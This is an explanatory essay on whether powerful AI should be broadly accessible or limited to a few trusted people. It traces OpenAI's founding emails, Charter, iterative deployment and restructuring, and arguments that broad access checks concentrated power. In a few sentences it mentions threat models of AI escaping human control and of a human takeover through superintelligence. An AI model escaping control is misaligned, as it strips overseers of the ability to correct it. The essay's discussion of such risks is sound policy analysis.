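# Who should control and use powerful AI: everyone or a trusted few

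## What can be shared: use, income, the ability to build, and control

If AI systems come to match or exceed people at most intellectual work, who may use them, who earns from them, and who sets their rules? Some people want nearly everyone to have access, so that no company, government or faction could use AI to dominate the rest. Others want to limit the most dangerous capabilities to a few people or institutions that have earned trust.

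OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. That goal is hard to object to, partly because it doesn't specify how people would benefit. A person might benefit from an AI system by using it, by receiving money or goods that others make with it, by building on it or changing it, or by having a say in what happens to it. Having one of these does not guarantee the others.

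### What counts as powerful AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) uses a demanding one, which requires a system to outperform at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The choice of definition has started to matter in practice. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If Brockman is right, the question of who should control AGI already applies to products on sale.

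Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse saw a serious chance that AI far smarter than humans would arrive within a decade.

An oracle is an AI that answers questions or provides solutions but does not act in the world. It might design a vaccine, but people would still have to make and administer it. Oracles come up often in arguments about sharing because their owner can give away the answers without giving away the AI.

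### Four things to share

Suppose a few people in a guarded building run a powerful AI that answers questions. They ask it for cures and publish every recipe, and factories sell the medicines at cost. Everyone on earth benefits, but nobody outside the building can ask the AI a question or influence whether the next one is about malaria or missile guidance.

Now suppose everyone has an excellent free chatbot on their phone, and a few people at one company write its rules. They decide which requests it refuses, how it treats disputed subjects and how long the company stores each conversation, and they can change any of this overnight. Everyone can use the chatbot, but control over it is as narrow as it was in the guarded building.

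*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard list of what can be shared separately. AI companies had been promising to "democratise" AI, and people discussing those promises kept using the word in different senses. The paper distinguishes four: democratising the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance.

Wide use is the most familiar form of sharing. People get entertainment, help with their work, or medical advice that would otherwise be too far away or too expensive, and developers learn from how the public uses and misuses the product. But Seger and colleagues doubt that everyone should have direct access to every AI tool. Few people other than pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from direct access to a drug discovery tool, for example, and anyone who has it could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. A designated user could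 run the tool under controlled conditions, and the resulting medicines could go to whoever needs them.

A patient who takes such a medicine benefits from AI without using it. Income, the paper's third meaning, can also reach people who never use AI. Sharing it means spreading the value that flows to the organisations that build and control advanced AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has said that it would be a failure if most of that value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Sharing income gives recipients more control than sharing goods, because they can choose what to buy with the money, whereas the people who run the oracle choose which cures to look for.

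Sharing the full ability to build AI takes more than releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Elizabeth Seger, speaking on a podcast of the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, compared weights to a music file, which is a meaningless string of numbers until a player turns it into sound. People who have the weights can retrain a model for a new purpose with relatively little data and computing power. But they also need the training code, the data and the documentation to understand how the developer made the model or to repeat the process. Seger concluded from this that people can cause many of the harms of open release with the weights alone, but need much more to gain many of its benefits.

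Most developers who call their models "open" publish only the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) reserves the term "fully open" for models whose developers publish everything, including the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the description of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

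Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, goes further and considers the democratisation of large models an illusion. Building one takes worldwide data collection, enormous computing power and a lot of human labour, and the builder has to repeat much of this work as systems age. Rehak calls such AI "the nuclear power of the digital world" because owners lease out access but keep control. This accurately describes how most people encounter AI, but it is too strong as a claim about what is possible. Seger and colleagues describe BLOOM, a language model in 46 languages that more than a thousand volunteers built in about a year with French government funding, and Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and published its weights, data and code. Rehak's scepticism has more force about whether such projects could keep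 up with companies that spend billions on a single model.

The fourth meaning, governance, is influence over whether to build a system, who may use it, and what to do with the proceeds. Seger and colleagues give it priority over the other three, arguing roughly that none of those is good in itself. Wide use and wide development can both do harm, and a scheme for spreading profits can deepen inequality if its managers run it badly. Each is worth having when it fits the interests and values of the people it affects, and those people should help decide whether it does. If they decide through a fair process to restrict a technology, as societies have done with certain medicines and nuclear weapons, the restriction is the democratic result.

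I would not be surprised to see a reader accept every step but the last.

A majority can vote to keep a tool from a minority that badly needs it. Also, no electorate covers everyone a global AI system affects, and the paper acknowledges that existing democratic institutions reach only as far as the borders of democratic countries. Until something fills that gap, a restriction imposed in the public's name may simply be a company's decision. The argument does establish the smaller point that wide access is not evidence of shared control.

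Products on sale in 2026 show this. Anyone with a paid plan can use Claude Fable 5.2, a model made by the American company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, automatic safeguards pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, and the company by default keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic's stated reason is that the model could help people carry out large cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The rules may well be good ones, but they were written by the company rather than its customers.

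### The ladder of access

Developers can release an AI model in degrees, though people often argue as if it were either open or closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, based on how a developer makes a system available: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, download, and fully open. For questions of control, it helps to sort by who has access. From narrowest to widest, the five levels are the developer's own staff, selected partners, verified users, the paying public, and anyone, through open weights.

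AI companies' own staff get to use new models first, and they often benefit a good deal from the head start. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's engineers used both models before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

Selected partners are organisations that the developer picks. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced the release of Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. The public got the same underlying model with the safeguards on.

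Individuals and organisations can apply to join OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak. OpenAI checks applicants' identities before admitting them and may ask about their abilities and the defensive work they plan to do. Approved users still face some refusals, may not resell their access, and may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI describing its aim as "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders". Because access requires approval, "democratizing" here means something narrower than making it available to everyone.

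The paying public needs only an account and money. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. At all four of these levels of access, the model stays on servers under the developer's rules, and the developer can watch what people do and cut them off. This is called structured access. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it, and the developer can't monitor them or cut them off.

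In late 2026, the leading models are available at several levels of access. Paying customers can use Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their strongest cybersecurity capabilities for partners and verified users. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. It found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December.

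Who can use a model depends on more than how openly it is released. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, meaning what a developer makes available, from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use and how useful the system is for the task. A very large model that anyone may download is of little use to a person without the hardware to run it. A simple interface also opens a model to malicious users with few computer skills, whether or not its weights are public.

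Someone also has to decide each model's level of access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that in earlier schemes, including Solaiman's, developers make this choice for their own products. It proposes that regulators run the tiers instead and sort people by purpose (learning, exploration or frontier work). This could move control from the company to regulators without changing the number of users.

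### Misuse by many, domination by a few

Two fears drive most of the debate. One is that wide access gives dangerous capabilities to people who want to do harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse list bioweapons, drone swarms and weapons nobody has yet thought of among the destructive technologies that rapid AI progress could bring. The other fear is that narrow access lets a small group impose its will on everybody else. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list a "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate danger from AI itself escaping human control.

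On the Carnegie Council podcast, Seger called this "a massive control problem on both sides". But misuse requires that someone can use or alter a system, while domination requires that a group has capabilities others lack and that nobody can check what it does with them. So in principle, a society could restrict use without concentrating control, for instance by making the people who run the oracle answer to a court or an elected body. One of the main disputes is whether such checks would hold against a group with far better AI than its overseers have.

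Seger noted that the dispute over opening models mostly concerns the most capable ones rather than the many smaller ones, and that a developer can keep a model closed at first, study how people use it, and open it later.

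## OpenAI's early plan and how it changed

OpenAI's founders had to decide how to share AI before they had built any that was useful. In private emails, many of which became public through a lawsuit between two of them, they described a technology that would serve everyone while a handful of people decided the hard questions about it. Over the next ten years, the company let far more people use its AI directly than the founders had expected, but the group of people who make the decisions has changed much less.

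### A Manhattan Project that would belong to the world

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology so that it belonged to the world, and the researchers would earn start-up-style rewards if the project worked. The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence.

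The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the first atomic bombs, is an odd model for OpenAI because one government got the result. Altman apparently had the recruiting in mind, since he hoped to sign up many of the top 50 or so people in the field, but he wanted the product to be shared widely. If a project that gathers the best researchers in order to be first succeeds, it will be the only owner of the technology for some time, and somebody will have to decide what to do with it until others catch up.

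In June, Altman proposed that the project create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman thought would remove some conflicts of interest. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

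The five would have had many decisions to make, because most of the questions about access to AI that people now argue over have no clear answer. One example is whether the public should have a tool that can design both medicines and poisons. Other cases are obvious and don't need a governing board, such as whether a malaria cure should go to people with malaria. Under the June plan, individuals would have had AI to pursue their own aims, but five people from the technology industry would have decided which AI they got and when they got it.

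By November the plan included a safety rule. Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this requirement. The board would start with Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher then at Google, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The rule restrained the staff, but the founders would choose the outsiders who were supposed to keep them in check. Altman did not mention anyone who could overrule the board if it released too much or too little.

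Musk and Altman then traded drafts of the public announcement. Musk's version promised to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" and to keep the power of digital intelligence from becoming "overly concentrated". Altman's kept the promise to disseminate the technology and said that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The launch text of 11 December 2015 changed both sentences, saying that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted this wording from OpenAI's website a day later.

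OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) no longer includes the word "safely" on the company's site, where the phrase is now "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The change may have come within a week of publication. On 17 December, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the phrase without "safely" in *Should AI Be Open?*, which the Future of Life Institute republished, though he may have shortened it himself. The edit is small but has some bearing on who decides, because a promise to distribute AI as widely as is safe requires someone to judge what is safe, and in 2015 that was the board.

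### Sharing the fruits and keeping the science

In his essay, Alexander argued against making AI open. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published emails sent the essay to Musk and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, replied on behalf of the founders.

Sutskever's reply considered a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability too quickly for others to respond. He argued that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with enough computers skip the difficult safety work and build an unsafe AI that sets off the takeoff. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits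 of AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup."

The argument holds if both suppositions are true, but Sutskever offered no evidence for either. It also addresses only the danger from unscrupulous outsiders. Keeping the science secret hinders them, but it also gives whoever holds the secret a larger advantage over everyone else, and Sutskever did not discuss how to limit that advantage in the email.

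The founders did not keep this reasoning entirely to themselves. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at *Wired* who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. For now it was, he wrote, but it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and in every case OpenAI would give away the benefits. (He added that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad one in check, an argument for broad access in its own right.)

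OpenAI's official language moved the same way. Fortune (2026) found that the company's annual filings for 2016 and 2017 referred to distributing "AI's benefits" as widely and evenly as possible, whereas the launch text had referred to distributing AI. A mission page that OpenAI published in about 2017 narrowed this to the benefits of AGI. Of the four things that people can share, OpenAI came closest in the launch text to promising use, along with much of the ability to build, since it also encouraged researchers to publish their papers and code. In the later wording, it promises goods or income, which the people in the guarded building could fully provide by publishing every cure.

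### The letter about an "AGI dictatorship"

The founders had always worried that one person or company would control AGI, and at first they had Google in mind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he said that he and the others had created OpenAI to keep AI's power widely distributed and out of the hands of any one company or person.

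Training experiments were growing quickly in 2017. In July, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras. This goal already departed from OpenAI's early plan to distribute AI evenly. When Musk forwarded an article on China's AI ambitions later that month, Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "Government project", with question marks in place of a date.

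A for-profit company needs owners, so the founders began to negotiate over control. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, recorded in August that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread out after an initial two or three years. Musk's terms appear in OpenAI (2024), *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a timeline the company published during the lawsuit. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. The board would grow to about 12 people, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world", and at that size he would have a quarter of the influence. He added that "we should probably lose" if everyone else on such a board opposed them.

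On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they had made a mistake in nearly accepting. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could build a different one. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI. They answered that he had shown in the negotiation how much control mattered to him, and that he might well keep it once the company made real progress.

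They also rejected Musk's reassurance, a common one in such arguments, that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so a threat to resign would count for little. This is a good argument, and it applies well beyond Musk. In 2017 two researchers could block a plan for control because the company could hardly exist without them. A company close to AGI, with thousands of staff and AI systems doing part of the research, would be much less dependent on any two people.

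The letter's writers also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return keep them quiet about control. OpenAI published the letter to defend itself against Musk, and the company's account of the negotiation tends to favor its side. But the letter's argument also weighs against OpenAI's own structure, because it concerns what a person could do with the control they have, whatever they intend. Musk ended the discussions the day the letter was sent and resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

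### What the Charter promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The Charter also says that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. By then, Sutskever's view of openness had become OpenAI's public policy. The company still published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

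The clause on power has an obvious gap because OpenAI decides what counts as "unduly". The clause is also a commitment about what OpenAI will enable others to do, and it is less clear how it applies to the power OpenAI itself would have as the owner of AGI.

Under the Charter, OpenAI would also stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The purpose was to prevent a race that left no time for precautions. But this would combine two leading projects into one, and the Charter has no plan for making the combined project accountable to anyone. The Charter also aims to avoid concentrating power, which in this case conflicts with reducing the danger of a race.

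### The oracle and its few users

In an OpenAI livestream in late October 2025, Altman described a change in how the company expected people to use AGI, which is a separate question from who would govern it. He said OpenAI had once thought of AGI as "this oracular thing in the sky" that would make wonderful things for people. Now the company wanted to build tools that people would use to create the future.

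Altman had been more explicit about the users in a May 2025 letter to employees, part of OpenAI's *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025). He wrote that many people could once imagine an oracle that told "scientists and presidents what to do". They thought it might be very dangerous, but that perhaps such a small group "could be trusted with it". Many people around OpenAI in its early days, he wrote, thought that AI should only be in the hands of "a few trusted people".

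Anyone who expected an oracle could sincerely believe in both benefits for all and access for a few. A small staff can put questions to an oracle and pass on the answers to everyone. Letting more people use it adds little benefit and some danger, since each new user might ask for a weapon. A personal assistant, by contrast, helps with someone's work or illness only if that person, or someone close to them, can use it.

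It is less certain how far OpenAI actually had such a plan. Altman was looking back over a decade and arguing for a structure that would let the company raise enough money to serve the whole world, and the contrast with a more exclusive past helped his case. He attributed the view to "a lot of people" and named nobody. His own email of June 2015 was about individual empowerment. But the institutions described in the early emails suit an oracle very well: a foundation that uses the technology for the world's good, a few people to settle hard cases, and a policy of sharing the fruits of the technology but not the science. The letter is good evidence that the idea was common around OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the founders had settled on it.

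### AGI as a series of systems

The case for limiting powerful AI to a few trusted users is strongest if AGI arrives all at once. OpenAI once expected a discontinuous moment when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, the company dropped that expectation and explained why it had mattered. It now regarded the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

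Each picture leads to a different idea of caution. If there is a single jump, developers can learn little from today's systems about the one that matters. They can only practice by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, and make sure the right people are in charge when the jump comes. If progress is gradual, each system is similar enough to the next for developers to learn from it. They release it, watch how people use and abuse it, improve the safeguards and release a stronger one, while the public and lawmakers get time to adapt. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. On this view, wide release is part of the safety work, and keeping AI among a few trusted people would deprive everyone of the experience they need.

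OpenAI had made much of this argument in a 2023 statement on its plans for AGI. It wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance all to be "widely and fairly shared", a much wider promise than the one about benefits alone. But it also expected the final stages of the transition to go fairly quickly, even if the start was slow. If so, iterative deployment would work worst when the stakes were highest, because developers would learn less from each system about the next and society would have less time to adapt between them. OpenAI said that if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

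### What GPT-2 was evidence for

People at OpenAI disagree about where iterative deployment came from. The dispute is about GPT-2, a model that nobody would now call dangerous. It could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration, later released a partial version, and released the full model after some months. Many academic researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

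In its March 2025 post, OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it was preparing for AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had been closely involved in the discussions about the release, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He said of the caution that "none of it" assumed AGI would arrive in a sudden jump.

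Brundage cared about the six-year-old GPT-2 release because of what it implied for later ones. If the caution was a mistake based on a bad theory, people who want to delay a future model look alarmist unless they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Brundage called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". But if the staged release was a reasonable response to uncertainty, GPT-2 turning out to be harmless doesn't count against it, just as a year without a fire doesn't count against buying insurance.

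Brundage's account of the history is more accurate. The reason OpenAI gave in 2019, quoted by The Decoder, was that people might use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". That worry is about ordinary misuse and doesn't depend on a theory of how AGI will arrive. Altman's more recent account also partly agrees with Brundage's. In April 2026 he called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He and Brundage still appear to differ on how much evidence a delay should require.

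Nolan also quotes outside critics of the method. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, pointed out that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would be so similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, objected that a gradual rollout can expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has dealt with them. Altman in effect answered such criticism by citing the record in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), where he called iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions ever and wrote that the world had so far done a good job of limiting the harms. That record is some evidence for the method, but it all comes from models less capable than the ones the critics are worried about.

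The March 2025 post also covered models whose dangers outweigh their benefits. OpenAI might limit such a model to trusted users, or withhold the AI and release only the technologies it develops. The second option is the earlier oracle plan, which OpenAI no longer expected to need but kept as a fallback.

### What it cost to build

OpenAI's need for money also pushed it towards wide use. Its backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, and it expected to use only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. Musk had pressed for the figure because $100 million would have sounded hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit, since the moral high ground was their biggest tool. That December Musk wrote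 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, governed by the nonprofit, with a cap on what investors could earn. OpenAI's financial needs kept growing. In his May 2025 letter, Altman wrote that serving everyone would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. In the October livestream, he said the company had already committed to about $1.4 trillion over many years.

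A company with bills like these needs customers. Altman wrote that in the early days he and his colleagues had not thought about products or a business model. Once they had both, putting AI in everyone's hands was a commercial aim as well as a moral one. The need for money can't fully explain that aim, because a company could also charge a few governments and drug makers very high prices for an oracle. Judging by Altman's letter, another reason is that people wanted the tools far more than anyone at OpenAI had foreseen. OpenAI mostly sells access to models on its own servers, so it benefits from having as many users as possible and has little reason to let them download the best models, although Altman also wrote that it wanted to open-source very capable ones.

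Altman also argued in the letter for removing the cap on investors' returns. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. The cap was a safeguard in case a single company ended up with an enormous share of the world's income. Removing it is reasonable if competition lasts, but if one company pulls far ahead, the original reason for the cap will apply again and the cap will no longer be in place.

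### Trading empowerment for resilience

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, states the aim of broad access more strongly than any of the early emails. Altman wrote that either a handful of companies will hold power by using and controlling superintelligence, or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". The first principle is to resist the consolidation of power. Altman added that broad access is not enough to achieve this, and that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and "not just" by AI labs.

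The fifth principle, adaptability, contains an exception. Altman could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Empowerment here means giving people wide freedom to use AI for their own goals. Resilience means society's ability to withstand the new dangers, and Altman gives the examples of models that make it easier to create a pathogen and models that are good at hacking. OpenAI may therefore limit people's access to AI, or their freedom in using it, while it considers a capability too dangerous. Daybreak, its programme for approved cyberdefenders, fits that description.

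There is a good argument for leaving room to change course. In 2015, the founders were wrong about what AI would cost, who the customers would be and how most people would first encounter it, and a company bound to their plan would have served the public badly. But Altman said "we" without specifying who would decide that such a period had begun, how long it could last, or who could end it if OpenAI did not. He promised that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed. That is useful because it lets outsiders object to a decision, but it does not give them a part in making it.

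The new principles do not include the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it. Altman instead expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

### Who controls the company

OpenAI's founding plan was for a few people to make decisions about AI that would benefit everyone. Its defenders can argue that every organisation has a board, and that a nonprofit board is about the best one could hope for because its directors gain nothing from selling dangerous products. They can also argue that the few did restrain one another, since two of the founders stopped Musk from taking control. But it took a private letter to do so, and the two founders said they had been afraid to raise the subject. The public had no part in this and learned of it years later.

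The one outside check on OpenAI came from state attorneys general, who can hold a charity to its purpose. Altman's email of November 2015 had described the future OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit. This check mattered in 2025, when OpenAI was planning to change its structure. After hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the board announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

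OpenAI's defence rests largely on that decision. The for-profit arm has become a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. In the October livestream, Altman said that the nonprofit would govern the corporation and start with about 26 per cent of its shares, and that on safety matters the corporation would be bound only by its mission. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) argued that its most powerful critics, including Musk, stood to profit if it failed and had sponsored a "false narrative". Musk owns a rival AI company, so it is fair to question his motives, but they don't affect whether the new structure works.

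Critics who do not compete with OpenAI have objected too. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that the founders chose a nonprofit because they believed a commercial owner of AGI would harm the public, and that they gave it a legally enforceable duty to put the public before investors. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, written while the new structure was still a proposal, warned that choosing the corporation's directors would not guarantee that the nonprofit could stop them from making harmful decisions for profit. It called for the corporation's charter to put the mission first. As Altman describes it, the final arrangement meets this demand on safety but leaves other matters, such as prices or who gets access, to a weighing of interests. Ebrahim, a critic quoted in Fortune, objects that neither the nonprofit's mission nor the corporation's explicitly mentions safety, so it will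 be hard to hold either board accountable for it.

Musk asked a court to undo the change and lost. PBS reports that an advisory jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jury did not decide his central claim that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal.

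The critics are right that appointing directors is a weak form of control if the directors can then favour investors. But even if the critics had won everything they wanted, a small board that the public does not elect would still have made OpenAI's decisions. They are defending a duty that state officials can enforce against that board, and to enforce it the officials need to know what the company is doing. In September 2026, with OpenAI's first report under the restructuring agreements due soon, Not For Private Gain (2026) set out what it thought the report should include so that the public and the attorneys general could judge whether the company was keeping to its mission.

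## How broad access could keep any one group in check

An attorney general who wants to restrain an AI company needs legal grounds and good information about what the company is doing. Many supporters of broad access would also have other people restrain the company, using AI about as good as its own.

OpenAI's founders made this argument from the beginning. In a 2015 interview quoted in Alexander's essay on openness, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil" who used its technology. Altman answered that humanity restrains its Dr. Evils because most people are good, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of one AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

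In his answers for *Wired*, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman wanted AI to extend individual human wills, so that many agents with "about the same capabilities" could "keep any one bad actor in check", though he didn't claim to have all the answers.

Several conditions must hold for broad access to keep any one group in check. Many people and organisations must have AI of similar strength, and they must be able to use it to defend themselves and to find out and publicise what the others are doing. Some of the many people examining the systems must notice the faults. Legislatures, courts and businesses must get used to AI while it is still weak enough that mistakes do little harm. If all these conditions hold, no group should get far enough ahead to rule the rest.

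Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, developed the argument at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). The essay responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard wrote that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will do no harm, and that the same is true of a computer or a pen. He argued that a regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore allow the public only a narrow service, such as a chatbot, while staff at the company that runs the service keep the full model. They can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster than anyone outside.

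Howard also doubted that the restrictions would hold. Weights are easy to copy, so criminals would steal them, while rich companies and governments would train their own models. That would leave the law-abiding public as the main group without full access. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and let everyone have the full model, since he expected most people to use it to create and protect.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, shares the concern in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not want openness at all costs. But he thinks "Safety is error correction", and that medicine, aviation and engineering progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies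 and public funders would give independent researchers the computing power and models they need to work at the frontier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if only a small group has superintelligent advice, that group may become difficult to hold to account. They expect advanced AI to be very good at strategy, including finding loopholes in rules and playing opponents off against each other. An official without comparable help would struggle to see what such a group was doing, let alone predict its next move. American and British civil servants who work on sensitive matters already can't easily use the best publicly available models.

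This version of the argument is less demanding than Brockman's. It requires that courts, legislatures, journalists and rivals have good AI, so some capabilities could still be withheld from the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse would widen access while keeping back particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon. However, an official who investigates an AI company with that company's own model is relying on the company's product for advice about the company itself.

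### Using a model and having one

Most broad access in 2026 is access to a service. Customers can use a hosted model to guard against other customers, but it protects them poorly against the company that runs it. Konwinski describes an example from mid-2026, when Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade a model's answers if a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected publicly that users would not know, and Anthropic reversed the policy, but it could have refused.

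Only another developer or open-weight models can counterbalance a developer, and by that standard there was a good deal of balance in 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Mozilla estimated that open models can do tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can.

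The balance is less even than these figures suggest. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier in December, almost twice the lag of the best Chinese model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, the skill people would most need to defend their own computers.

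People with the same model can also differ enormously in what they can do with it. Someone who can run a million copies can search the world's software for weaknesses, while someone who can run ten might manage to check their own website. Bostrom (2017) argued that once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. He expected sharing the algorithms to tie influence over the future more closely to existing wealth and power.

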